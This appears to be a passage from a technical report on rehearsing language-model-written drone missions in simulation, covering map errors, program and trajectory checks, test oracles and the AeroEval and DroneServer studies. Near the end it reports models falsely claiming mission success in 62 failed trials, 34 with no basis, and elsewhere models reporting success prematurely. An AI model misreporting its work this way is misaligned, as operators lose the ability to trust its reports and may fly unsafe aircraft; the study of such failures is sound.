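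Repeating the simulation would not reveal a map error that the plan and the simulated tower share, so the operator can subtract the map's maximum error from the closest distance in the simulator's record. If that error is 1 m, a plan has to stay at least 11 m away in simulation. If it is 6 m, which the FAA's best accuracy code allows, the plan has to stay at least 16 m away. No plan that takes photographs from 15 m could then pass, so the operator would need to survey the tower first.

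Individual errors can exceed the RMSE, so an operator who has only that figure should subtract more than its value from the margin. The drone's own navigation error also reduces the margin.

### Heights measured from different zero levels

Every map height is measured from a zero level called a datum. According to EMD's *Copernicus DEM*, Copernicus heights are relative to a geoid, which approximates average sea level. Satellite receivers first compute height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth. The geoid and the ellipsoid can be tens of metres apart.

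A digital twin that mixes ellipsoid and sea-level heights can place part of a tower underground. Suppose ellipsoid heights at the site are 30 m greater than sea-level heights, and the tower is 35 m tall. If the terrain uses ellipsoid heights and the tower uses sea-level heights, only the top 5 m of the tower stands above the simulated ground. A route that would hit the real tower 20 m above the ground would then pass the simulated test. The operator can catch this error by comparing the simulated tower's height above the pad with a measurement made on site.

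Two products from the same software can also be inconsistent with each other. On Google's question-and-answer page, a Cesium product manager advised developers not to combine Google's tiles with Cesium's own terrain because the two used different reference systems.

Even with the right datum, the real drone's altitude reading may be wrong. Russell Bernal and colleagues flew the same drone twice in one day over a field that their map placed 274–275 m above sea level. On the ground, the drone reported 280 m in one test and 270 m and then 272 m in the other. Low flights are therefore safer when planned with heights measured from the take-off point, provided that the twin has the right height difference between the pad and the tower.

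### Wires, branches and cranes

Thin objects are easy to leave out of a digital twin, but they can bring down a drone. In November 2026, an Amazon delivery drone hit a fibre-optic cable near Detroit and crashed into a residential area, damaging a garage (Javed and Schwartz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). Federal regulators opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). A rehearsal could have warned of the cable only if someone had put it in the simulated world, though the crash does not establish that a map was at fault.

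Official obstacle data would often not help. The FAA's *Digital Obstacle File (DOF)* covers structures taller than 200 feet (61 m) and some lower ones near airports, so a 35 m water tower might not appear. The FAA's *Obstacle Data* explains that the file stores a power line as one point, at the highest part of the sagging wire, without the line's direction, so a user has to find the pylons and work out where the wire runs.

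Converting a 3D model into a grid can also remove a wire that was in the model. *DroneWiS* (Zhang and Agrawal, 2024) divided a digital copy of a university campus into 1 m cubes and marked a cube as occupied if anything blocked one of the three lines between the centres of its opposite faces. A wire that ran parallel to the grid but off-centre could miss all these lines, so every cube along it would be marked as empty. The paper used the grid to compute airflow around buildings, where one wire makes little difference. For a collision test, the operator should add wires and branches separately, with a wide buffer.

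A temporary obstacle can make even a recent survey wrong. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* gives a timeline of an accident in Arizona on October 1, 2025. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 06:58 and found no obstacles. Workers raised a crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and a delivery drone hit it at 09:49, less than three hours after the scan. A second drone then hit the same crane. DroneDJ reported that Amazon added more visual inspections for moving obstructions.

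A late update to the digital twin might not have revealed the danger. The crane operator estimated the crane's height at 197.3 feet, and the planned route was at about 200 feet. On those figures, a simulated drone could have cleared the crane by 2.7 feet (0.8 m), and a test that checked only for collisions would have accepted the flight. Temporary obstacles need their own minimum clearance, and the site needs to be checked shortly before take-off.

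### When the description and the simulated world disagree

The language model's information about a site can come from a different map than the one used to build the simulated world. The planner in *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) finds places by searching OpenStreetMap for keywords. *LMPath* (2026) uses a language model and satellite images to plan searches, and a real drone flew its routes. Neither method ensures that a simulator built from other data has the same objects in the same places as the map or images.

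If the description places the tower 4 m west of its position in the simulator, a drone that exactly follows a circle of 15 m radius around the described tower will come within 11 m of the simulated one. The rehearsal then partly measures the mismatch between the description and the simulator. If the description leaves out a cable that the simulated world contains, the rehearsal may at least reveal the collision.

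The simplest way to keep the simulated world, the geofence and the text description consistent is to generate all three from one site file. Any error in the file will then appear in all three, so someone still has to compare the file with the real site.

### Rehearsals over real places

*SADE-SIM* (Vadnala, Parzianello and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates fleets of drones over copies of real places. It runs PX4 in software-in-the-loop (SITL) mode, with Gazebo simulating the physics and Unreal Engine rendering scenery streamed by Cesium. Gazebo and Unreal Engine share one geographic origin, and Gazebo sends the drones' positions 1,000 times a second so that the images match the physics.

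SADE-SIM scans ground and roof heights from the Cesium model and stores them in a file. During the flight, it looks up the height below each drone and places a small, flat collision surface there. A drone can therefore land on a roof where its camera shows one. This surface does not represent walls beside the drone, so for the water tower, the operator would need to add a solid tower to Gazebo or compute the clearance with a script.

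Vadnala and colleagues tested the system with an imaginary emergency at a museum in downtown Chicago. Of the 32 simulated drones, 5 belonged to public safety teams, 10 to news agencies and 17 to recreational flyers. Each drone's program had to request permission to enter a restricted zone. The public safety drones received permission and stayed above the zone's 350-foot minimum height, while the others turned away at the boundary.

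The test showed that the zone, the permission service and the pilot programs could work together. Every program requested permission and followed the response, so the test did not show whether the zone would stop a drone whose program made no request. The pilot programs were Python code supplied for the test rather than plans from a language model, and Vadnala and colleagues report no real flights for comparison.

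Other teams have built digital twins for particular aircraft. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) rehearsed flights without satellite navigation between two points 2.4 km apart near Boulder, Colorado. It ran ArduPilot with map layers for elevation, roads, buildings and obstacles. *SoraNav* (2025) matched small real spaces with simulated ones for a drone that takes directions from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The drone's onboard software could run either in PX4's software-in-the-loop simulation or on the real aircraft.

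Russell Bernal and colleagues tested their terrain model on a farm in Michigan. They told a drone to aim its camera at a point with known coordinates, then used the terrain model to compute where the camera was pointing. The horizontal error averaged about 1.5 m and reached 4.2 m, while the height error stayed below 1 m. These figures combine errors in the terrain model with errors in the drone's position and camera angle. A tower operator could run a similar check during a short supervised flight by hovering the drone well away from the tower, aiming the camera at the tower's mapped position and seeing how far off-centre the tower appears.

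## Running the checks in order, and what simulated flight catches

Once the simulated autopilot and site are ready, the operator can start testing candidates. A simulated flight is the most informative test, but a look at the program first can catch some faults in under a second and find others that the flight would miss. A sensible order is:

1. Parse the program to find malformed code, such as an unclosed bracket.
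2. Check that every function it calls exists and receives the right kind of values.
3. Compare the program with the request. For the water tower, this means looking for three heights, three photographs and a return flight.
4. Fly the program in simulation.
5. Examine the recorded track.

The first three checks are program checks, which examine the text without flying it. For a waypoint list, they cover command numbers and parameters instead of code. If the model makes live tool calls, the ground server has to check each call as it arrives.

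All five belong to a nominal rehearsal, which assumes calm air, working sensors and a full battery.

### Why the program checks come first

The simplest reason to run the checks in order is to save time. One of Astu and Simmhan's test missions, a search for radio towers, takes 57 minutes to fly. A misspelt function name near the end of the program could waste most of that time, but a check of the function names would find it at once.

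Program checks also make a failed flight easier to explain. If the simulated drone hits a building, the model may have called the wrong function, misread the request or lacked the building's location. The first two are less likely if the program passed its checks.

A simulated flight also tests only the lines of code that run during it. Python doesn't report a call to a nonexistent function until it runs that line. The delivery request described earlier told the drone to abandon its deliveries if it was going to run out of battery. In a simulated flight where nothing goes wrong, the battery lasts, so a misspelt function name in the code for abandoning deliveries would cause no error until a real flight ran low on power.

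After any correction, the program should go back to the first check, because a new route can introduce a new coding error. Some systems also alter the plan themselves. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes one that checks every movement command against a geofence and an altitude band. It cancels a command that would cross the geofence, but it changes an altitude outside the band to the nearest limit. If a plan takes the drone over the 35 m water tower at 50 m and the upper limit is 30 m, the system would lower the drone to 30 m and fly it into the tower. The simulation therefore has to include every automatic correction that the real flight will have.

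| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Malformed code | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Function calls | Nonexistent functions, wrong values, missing preparatory steps | Correct calls with the wrong coordinates |
| Comparison with the request | A missing delivery, photograph or return leg | A route that passes through a building |
| Simulated flight | Errors while running, a mission that won't start, collisions | Faults in code that doesn't run |
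| Track | Too little clearance, wrong altitude or order, gaps in coverage | Conflicts with objects missing from the simulated site |

The earlier tower plan, with photo points 120 degrees apart, shows why the track needs its own check. The plan would pass every program check, and with a tower radius of 5 m, the simulated drone would clear the wall by 2.5 m and land safely. Only the recorded track would show that it had broken the 10 m limit.

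Other faults don't appear in the plan. Uysal and colleagues gave their system 108 requests in simulation and found problems in how the autopilot's arming of the motors interacted with its switch to offboard mode, in which an outside computer steers the drone. They report no success rates, but the example shows why a plan that satisfies every written rule still needs a simulated flight.

Work on a household robot also supports careful program checks. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, built a checker that tracks which steps depend on others, so it can catch a program that tells the robot to navigate before starting its mapping software. A further check looks for collisions as the robot moves and gathers more information about its surroundings. On 35 simulated tasks, more than 88% of programs succeeded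 with each of five language models, while three methods with weaker checks or none stayed below 60%. The checks may not explain the whole difference, because the models also wrote in a simplified robot language. Success meant only that the program ran without errors or failures, not that it did what the person wanted.

### How AeroEval works

Astu and colleagues built AeroEval to run all five checks on drone programs and measured what the checks contributed. Ordinary software parses the program and looks up its function names. A language model then judges whether the calls are in a sensible order and whether the program covers each part of the request.

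Programs that pass the earlier checks then run in a simulator. For simple navigation tasks, software compares the flown waypoints with a reference path. Both must have the same number of waypoints, and each flown point must lie within 2 m of its counterpart. This comparison would miss the fault in the tower plan because the fault occurs between waypoints.

Many missions have no single correct path. For these, a language model reads the request, the program, a description of the site and a list of the drone's positions, headings and hover times. It has no geometry software, so it has to work out from text and numbers whether the drone cleared a building or covered a field.

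When a program fails, AeroEval sends the diagnosis back to the model that wrote it, and the model tries again. If no program passes within the allowed number of attempts, a person takes over.

Astu and colleagues tested AeroEval in two simulators. They ran the 20 navigation tasks in AirSim, using tasks that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed to need 6 to 19 actions each in *Large Language Model-Driven Closed-Loop UAV Operation with Semantic Observations*. One task is to fly a figure of eight made of two 5 m squares, with the drone always facing its direction of travel.

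The other tests used Gazebo and a PX4 quadcopter in a simulated area with roads, buildings, farms and radio towers. The five mission types were delivering to three places, filming a field from its edges, following a power cable, finding and inspecting radio towers, and finding and following a person. Each type had ten runs, with up to 15 programs per run. By default, OpenAI's o3-mini both wrote and judged the programs.

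### What the checks caught

AeroEval completed 19 of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 11 for Wang and colleagues' system, which already revises its programs after simulated flights. AeroEval completed all nine tasks that this system had failed, but failed one that it had completed. In that task, no program both reached the right altitude and kept the right heading around a square.

On the five longer missions, a single program without AeroEval succeeded in 17 of 50 runs. With AeroEval, 44 of 50 runs ended with an accepted program. The table shows where the programs failed. The number that failed the program checks is the difference between the published counts.

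| Mission | Runs accepted, of 10 | Programs written | Failed program checks | Failed in or after simulated flight | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10 | 60 | 35 | 12 | 13 |
| Farm survey | 8 | 75 | 39 | 27 | 9 |
| Cable inspection | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Radio-tower inspection | 6 | 128 | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Search and track | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 44 | 293 | 142 | 103 | 48 |

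Of the 293 programs, 151 passed the program checks but only 48 passed everything. The paper also reports 44 accepted programs, which matches the number of successful runs. A run should end at its first accepted program, so the other four are puzzling. Three were delivery programs and one was a farm survey, and Astu and colleagues don't explain them.

The five missions were repeated with program checks alone, with trajectory checks alone and with both, to find out what each group of checks contributed. Each run allowed one program and up to three rewrites. The success rates were 44%, 56% and 88%, respectively. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so the test does not show that either group is better than the other, but using both clearly worked better than using either alone.

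The average for program checks was 44%, but they were enough in all 20 cable and search runs and in only 2 of the other 30, where success depended much more on the site's geometry. Delivery programs took a direct path and flew into a building in 8 of 10 runs. All ten farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field, and all ten radio-tower inspections flew at the wrong altitude or left too much space between passes.

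Trajectory checks alone had different weaknesses. Search programs used drone functions incorrectly in 4 of 10 runs and made unnecessary turns in 2. Three of the ten farm surveys ran out of attempts, and the trajectory judge wrongly accepted a fourth.

### How far to trust the 88%

AeroEval's success rate in the main test is the share of runs in which its own validators accepted a program, so any faulty program they accepted counts as a success.

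Astu and colleagues compared the trajectory judge with expert verdicts on 15 recorded flights. The experts rejected 12, and the judge accepted 3 of those, a false-acceptance rate of 25%. It also accepted all 3 good flights. With only 12 bad flights, the 95% range for the false-acceptance rate is about 9% to 53%.

Running the same model again would have helped little, because its verdict was the same in all three repeats for 14 of the 15 flights. At least two of its three false acceptances must therefore have occurred in every repeat.

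A rough calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Of the 151 programs that passed the program checks, 103 failed later and 48 were accepted. If the judge never rejects a good flight but wrongly accepts a quarter of bad ones, those 103 are three-quarters of the bad flights. About 34 more bad flights would then have passed, and only about 14 of the 48 accepted programs would be sound. At a false-acceptance rate of 9%, about 38 would be sound. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because the 15 labelled flights may not be typical, but an operator should not read 88% acceptance as an 88% chance that the mission is right.

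Using one model as both writer and judge adds another risk, because it may misunderstand the request in the same way twice. On Wang and colleagues' 20 harder tasks, o3-mini succeeded 66.7% of the time without feedback. Success fell to 50% when the instance that wrote the code also judged and revised it, but rose to 85% when a separate instance of o3-mini, with its own rules and examples, judged the code. AeroEval also gives the writer and judge separate instructions, though Astu and colleagues acknowledge that the two may still make correlated errors.

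The comparison with a single program also favours AeroEval, which had up to 15 attempts. The three-way comparison is fairer because every version had four. However, AeroEval scored 88% both there and in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain why. A limit of four attempts should have made it noticeably less successful, because delivery runs in the main test used six programs on average and radio-tower runs used 12.8.

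The starting scores are uncertain too. AeroEval's longer missions used programs from AeroGen, for which Astu and Simmhan reported first-attempt success rates of 64% with o3-mini and 92% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AeroEval paper reports 34% and 42% for AeroGen with the same models. Wang and colleagues report 85% on the navigation tasks for the system that scored 55% in AeroEval's tests. Different conditions may explain part of these gaps, such as the one obstacle that AeroEval's tests varied between runs. But if the higher starting scores are closer to the truth, AeroEval added much less than its headline result suggests.

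The failure counts also depend on the model that wrote the programs, o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025. Newer models do much better, and in Astu and Simmhan's tests both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect first-attempt scores. An operator with a current model should expect fewer rejected programs than in AeroEval. The finding that the checks catch different faults is more likely to hold for newer models, because a program's text alone cannot show whether its route clears a building.

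### Cost, time and three real flights

Cost is unlikely to deter anyone from running these checks. With o3-mini, the 293 programs cost roughly $9 in model fees. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost two to five times as much per attempt. It got 47 of 50 runs accepted, too close to o3-mini's 44 to show that it was more reliable.

Without the simulated flight, the median attempt with o3-mini took between 49 seconds and almost ten minutes, depending on the mission. The program checks took at most 30% of the total time and the trajectory checks at most 25%. Writing the programs and flying them in simulation took most of the rest.

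Astu and colleagues also flew three accepted missions on a DJI Ryze Tello, a small consumer drone. They flew the delivery, farm survey and search missions once each, and all three succeeded without intervention. An expert reviewed each program beforehand and supervised each flight.

The flights took place in an open field about 50 m in radius, with shorter routes to suit the Tello's battery, which made them much easier than a delivery through a town. The field had no building in the way, so the delivery flight could not test for the fault that had caused 8 of 10 simulated failures. Three successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a drone that failed on 30% of its flights would still complete three in a row about a third of the time.

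### Faults that a nominal rehearsal catches well

Simulation was already useful for finding faults in drone software before language models began writing missions. In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, Timperley, Afzal and colleagues found that most of the ArduPilot bugs they studied appear under simple conditions that are easy to reproduce in software. Those bugs were in the autopilot, but many faults in mission plans are just as easy to reproduce.

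| Fault | Example | What the rehearsal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a mapped object | A delivery route goes through a building | A solid copy of the object in the right place |
| Wrong altitude or order | The drone photographs the tower from below the pad's height, or returns before the last photograph | The correct pad height and a timed record of positions and actions |
| Incomplete coverage | Survey passes are too far apart | The drone's track, height and camera angle |
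| Missing transition | The drone finds a person but keeps searching | A simulated person for it to find |
| Invalid command | The program calls a nonexistent function, or the autopilot rejects the plan | Program checks and the real autopilot software |

Coverage is easy to misjudge from the route alone, because a camera's view of the ground is wider from higher up. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view points straight down. At 45 m it covers a strip 52 m wide, so passes 45 m apart overlap. At 30 m the strip is only 35 m wide, and the same passes leave gaps of about 10 m. The two routes look identical on a map, but the lower flight could miss a person standing in a gap.

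To test a transition, the operator has to make its trigger happen. A search mission needs at least two rehearsals, one with a person to find and one without. The second shows whether the drone finishes the search and comes home when it finds nobody.

Some invalid plans never start. For example, if a plan conflicts with a geofence, PX4 notifies the user and switches to Hold mode. A test that only counted collisions would give this plan a perfect score, so the operator also has to check that the drone completed the mission.

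*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) uses simple rules to sort failed simulated missions by cause. One category covers missions with at least three collisions, and another covers missions that end without meeting their objectives. In a third, the model reports success within the first few steps, often before the drone is close to its target. The mix of failures differed greatly between models, so an operator who switches models should repeat every check, including those the old model always passed.

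Even a complete flight record helps only if someone checks the right part of it. Ramos Silva and Burke's original scoring of the ten-second hover checked only the height and the landing, and every trial passed. Once the hover itself counted, the number of models that passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot fell from eight of eleven to one.

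## Judging whether the simulated flight did what the operator asked

Those hover trials show that a test oracle can detect only the faults its rules and records cover. Researchers use four main kinds of oracle, and each could misjudge the water-tower flight in a different way.

| Test oracle | What it needs | A good flight it could reject | A bad flight it could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | One correct path and a tolerance | The drone photographs the tower from another side | The drone follows the path but takes no pictures |
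| Measurable criteria | A number for each requirement and a record of each quantity | The drone lands 1.1 m from the pad's centre when the limit is 1 m | The drone breaks a requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Temporal logic | A formula and a timed flight record | The formula fixes an order of heights that the operator never asked for | The formula has an if-then condition the wrong way round |
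| Language or vision model | A readable record or video, and flights with known verdicts for testing the judge | The judge overlooks the tower in a dark picture | The judge misjudges a distance |

### Comparing the flight with a reference path

A reference path works well when the operator has already approved a flight and wants to repeat it, for example after a firmware update. Any large difference between the approved track and the new one is then worth investigating.

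Comparing a simulated flight with a reference track works badly for a new request, because the same instruction can be carried out correctly in many ways. For *UAV-Flow++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 30,692 short flights by expert pilots, who flew each instruction from several starting positions and directions. Commands with the same meaning produced different tracks. The researchers score simulated flights on how well the drone performed the manoeuvre and whether it finished where the instruction required.

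The tower request doesn't specify a side of the tower. If the reference path puts the photo points 15 m north of the tower and a candidate puts them 15 m south, each point is 30 m from its counterpart. AeroEval's 2 m tolerance would reject the candidate, although the operator might be happy with the pictures. Raising the tolerance to 30 m would allow this flight, but it would also allow one that hits the tower.

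### Setting measurable criteria

A list of measurable criteria accepts any path that stays within the limits. For the tower, the list might be:

- The drone stays at least 10 m from the tower's centre line.
- It hovers for 20 seconds at each of three heights, 10, 20 and 30 m above the pad, while 14 to 16 m from the centre line.
- It takes a picture during each hover, with the camera pointing at the tower.
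- It lands within 1 m of the pad's centre with at least 20 Wh left.

A short script can check all of these against the simulator's record. The limits are partly arbitrary, and one that suits one mission can be useless for another. Ramos Silva and Burke counted a drone as having reached a point if it came within 20 m. Only three more of their trials would have failed with a 15 m limit. But a 20 m limit would be too loose for a mission that requires a photograph from 15 m.

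Some runs, such as those in which the simulator crashes, should count as neither a pass nor a fail. The oracle therefore needs a third verdict for invalid runs. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* includes such a verdict in its decision tree.

### Temporal logic and the margin of a pass

Requirements about time are easy to write loosely. For example, "hover at each height" needs a duration, and "then come back" needs an order. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for stating such requirements exactly. It applies operators, mainly "always", "eventually" and "until", to measured quantities such as height or distance.

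A program can evaluate an STL formula on a flight record and return its robustness, the margin by which the flight met the requirement. A negative value means the flight failed the requirement. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating robustness for a drone: "always" takes the smallest margin over a period, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

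If d(t) is the drone's distance from the tower at time t, the 10 m limit becomes:

robustness of "always at least 10 m away" = smallest value of d(t) − 10

If the drone must stay at least 10 m from the tower, a flight with a closest approach of 11.2 m has a robustness of 1.2 m, so it passes. The earlier plan came within 7.5 m of the tower, which gives a robustness of −2.5 m, so it fails.

On its own, this formula would also pass a drone that never took off. The pad is 1,500 m from the tower, so a drone sitting on it has a robustness of 1,490 m, far higher than that of any drone that does the job. The formula therefore also has to require the hovers. For the lowest height, the requirement is "eventually, for 20 seconds without a break, the height is within 1 m of 10 m and the distance is within 1 m of 15 m". If h(t) is the height, the margin at each moment is the smaller of 1 − |h(t) − 10|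 and 1 − |d(t) − 15|. The program finds the smallest margin in every 20-second period of the flight, then keeps the largest of these.

One flight might produce these results:

| Requirement | Worst value | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Always at least 10 m away | 11.2 m from the tower | 1.2 m |
| Hold at 10 m | 0.3 m from the target height or distance | 0.7 m |
| Hold at 20 m | 0.6 m off | 0.4 m |
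| Hold at 30 m | 0.5 m off | 0.5 m |
| All four together | | 0.4 m |

The flight as a whole passes by 0.4 m, the smallest of the four margins. If the drone had drifted another half metre during the hold at 20 m, the flight would have failed.

Three details can spoil a calculation like this:

- A sparse record can miss the closest approach. If a drone flying at 10 m/s passes 9.6 m from the tower and the record has one position per second, the nearest two positions could each be 10.8 m away. The flight would wrongly pass by 0.8 m. Ten positions per second would reveal the fault.
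- "Eventually on the pad" is true before take-off. The formula has to require the drone to be on the pad at the end.
- Margins in different units do not combine. If the drone lands with 26 Wh, it meets the battery requirement by 6 Wh, but there is no sense in asking whether 6 Wh is smaller than 0.4 m. The operator should read such margins separately.

Even with those details right, the formula covers only part of what the operator wanted. A drone could meet all four requirements without taking a picture. It could also circle the tower instead of hovering, because the formula limits its height and distance but not its speed. Someone also had to choose 10, 20 and 30 m, and those values may leave out something the operator wanted to see, such as a crack at 33 m.

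The formula also depends on whether "away from the tower" means away from its centre or its wall. The tower has a radius of 5 m, so a drone 11.2 m from its centre is 6.2 m from its wall. If the operator meant 10 m from the wall, the flight falls short by 3.8 m instead of meeting the requirement with 1.2 m to spare.

### Translating a request into a formula

Few operators can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requests into it. Some researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler notation built from statements that are either true or false, such as "the drone is on the pad".

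Ping and colleagues trained a small language model on 20,000 pairs of sentences and STL formulas and tested it on 4,000 more from the same collection. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used 1,475 computer-generated LTL formulas, each worded four ways. The tests used placeholder terms first, then real terms for a two-wheeled vehicle and its map. In *ReasonSTL* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues used engineering requirements with physical units and durations, such as "within half an hour".

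| Test | Translator | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the training collection (Ping and colleagues) | Small model, trained for the task | 98% |
| The same sentences | The same model, untrained | 45% |
| Computer-generated formulas, placeholder terms (*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control*) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68–69% |
| Similar formulas for a particular vehicle and map | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
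| English engineering requirements, checked by people (Ye and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% |

The 98% comes from sentences much like the training examples, so an operator should not expect it for an unusual request. The other figures come from a model that is no longer among the strongest, and current models may do better. Scores also depend on the scoring method. When Ye and colleagues used software to compare each formula with a reference answer, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26%. People who checked the meaning of 100 sampled formulas accepted twice that share.

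Accuracy in the computer-generated test fell as the formulas became more complex, while sentence length had less effect. A short request can therefore be hard to translate if it combines several conditions.

Matching a formula's terms to the real system is also often difficult. *GinSign* (2025) tested an older translator, Lang2LTL, in three settings, including search and rescue. Lang2LTL's formulas always had the right logical structure, but only 39% to 74% were correct when each term also had to refer to the right thing. In the tower mission, a formula could have the right structure but use the distance to the pad instead of the distance to the tower.

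Models can also reverse an if-then condition. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that several models often did this with the same requirement, although they handled most of the others well. For the tower, the correct condition might be "if the drone takes a picture, it is 15 m away". The reverse, "if the drone is 15 m away, it takes a picture", would reject a good flight that crossed the 15 m line with the camera off and would allow an extra picture from 50 m.

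Software can at least guarantee that the formula is well formed. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) have a small model answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. Ordinary code then assembles the formula from the answers. On instructions for a mine rover, this method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best language model they had trained for the task. But they note that a well-formed formula can still differ from what the user meant.

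Showing the formula to a person is a weak safeguard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of STL rules would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. Some of them already knew formal methods. They were right 45% of the time on average, and they tended to approve invalid rules.

There are two better ways to check a formula. The software in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control* uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into plain English and asks the user to confirm the result. The operator can also run the formula on flight records with known verdicts, much as *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies sample records for checking formulas. In the tower example, a correct formula rejects a flight that passes the tower at 9 m, one that hovers for only five seconds, and one that never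 leaves the pad.

### Using a language or vision model as the judge

A model can judge things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a picture is clear enough to show rust, but it is a poor choice for anything a script can measure. AeroEval's judge, which had to work out distances from text, accepted 3 of 12 bad flights. Astu and colleagues gave the same 15 flights to a second model, which agreed with the first on 13, so it must have accepted at least one of those three bad flights too.

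None of these studies tests how well vision models judge video of drone missions, but researchers have tested them on video of robot arms. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly. Guessing would score 0.50. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning did not correct this.

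The models did well when the outcome depended on visible movement but badly when it depended on whether two parts had touched. By analogy, a vision model might reliably notice that the tower is missing from a picture, but an operator should not rely on it to tell 9.6 m from 10.4 m.

A specialised judge can do much better on familiar equipment. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a model trained on robot recordings reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by one type of arm. But on laboratories and robots it had not seen, it was no better than the model it was built from at separating successes from failures.

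Judges can also err by rejecting successful attempts. *OSCAR* (2026) compared a vision model's verdicts with human labels for 50 successful and 50 failed robot attempts. The model recognised 45 of the failures but only 33 of the successes. For a drone rehearsal, this bias is safer than FailBench's, because rejecting a good plan wastes time while accepting a bad one can destroy an aircraft.

An operator therefore has to test a judge on flights like the ones it will assess, and most of the test flights should be bad. To be 95% confident that the judge accepts fewer than 5% of bad flights, the operator would need to see it reject 59 bad flights in a row. Spoiling good flights is a quick way to produce bad ones, but Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recognise the method used to create the failures, so some of the 59 should have failed naturally.

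### How the DroneServer study scored its flights

Ramos Silva and Burke's study of their server, DroneServer, judged flights by measurable criteria and gave the models no access to the evidence. In the December 2026 version, the researchers report 1,070 trials, each with one model flying one mission once. They scored 1,037 and excluded the other 33, mostly because a model provider's failure or one of the study's limits had stopped the trial before a verdict.

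In each trial, the software sent the model a request in plain English and gave no further instructions. The model called functions until it reported that the mission was finished or reached a limit on time, cost or number of calls. The verdict was based on three records: telemetry from a separate recorder, the server's log and a copy of the messages between the server and the autopilot. The model could not write to any of them. The researchers stored the model's closing report separately and compared it with the verdict.

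By this standard, 913 trials passed and 124 failed. The models reported success in 62 of the failed trials. These false reports made up at least 6% of all reports of success, because the models could have correctly reported success in at most 913 trials. More importantly, an operator who relied on the reports would have missed half of the failures.

The researchers read all 62 transcripts to find where the false reports came from:

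| Source of the false report | Trials |
|---|---|
| The server wrongly said that the mission was complete | 5 |
| The server said something true that sounded like completion | 23 |
| Nothing from the server supported the claim | 34 |

In the middle group, the usual cause was the premature "success" message mentioned earlier. The model sent the next command as if the drone had already arrived. This error contributed to 20 failures, the largest group in the study. A clearer message, such as "command accepted, 60 m to go", could prevent many of them.

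Better messages would help less with the 34 reports that the models made up. In one closing message, a model wrote that the mission was complete and the drone was 1,209 m from the launch point.

Models coped much better with errors when a clear refusal gave them something to correct than when they received a misleading "success". In 27 trials of routine missions, the server refused at least one command, for instance because the command broke a height limit, and 22 of these trials still passed.

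### How one criterion changed the result

The main result covers six routine missions, such as flying a 60 m square or returning to the launch point. Requiring a hold of 8 to 12 seconds in the hover mission cut the number of models that passed at least 90% of these trials from seven to three on PX4 and from eight to one on ArduPilot. A single mission could have this effect because each model normally flew each mission five times, so it needed 27 passes out of 30 and would fall short by failing four holds.

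The stricter criterion may not be the right one, because "about ten seconds" is open to interpretation. Of the 110 holds, 26 lasted 8 to 12 seconds and 57 lasted at least 8 seconds. A long hold does little harm when photographing the tower. Ten extra seconds would use about 0.7 Wh, so the operator might reasonably set only a minimum hold time and rely on the battery criterion to reject flights that hover too long.

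Other criteria changed after the researchers had seen results. On the long survey mission, one of nine trials passed at first, and three passed after the researchers raised the limits on cost and number of calls. They also repeated some failed trials but did not replace any passing ones, so the pass rates could only rise or stay the same. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed 96% of the time if every failure were retried once. Ramos Silva and Burke publish both the original and revised results and describe the rates for repeated trials as upper estimates.

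#### A failure that was not the model's fault

A "fail" verdict does not identify the cause of the failure. In the mission that required uploading a plan, 25 of 45 scored PX4 trials passed. Thirteen of the 20 failures involved the server defect described earlier, in which the server accepts a plan but the drone does not fly it. The defect is in the mission executor, which starts an uploaded plan and follows its progress, but the researchers have not yet found what causes it.

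They counted all 13 as failures, which is correct for judging whether the whole system works but misleading for choosing a model, because the model's plan was correct in 11 of them. Excluding those 11 trials raises the pass rate from 56% to 74%. An oracle should therefore report the verdict and the likely cause separately.

#### The real flights

Of the 27 scored flights on real aircraft, all in netted cages, 25 passed. The researchers treat these flights as demonstrations and leave them out of the models' pass rates.

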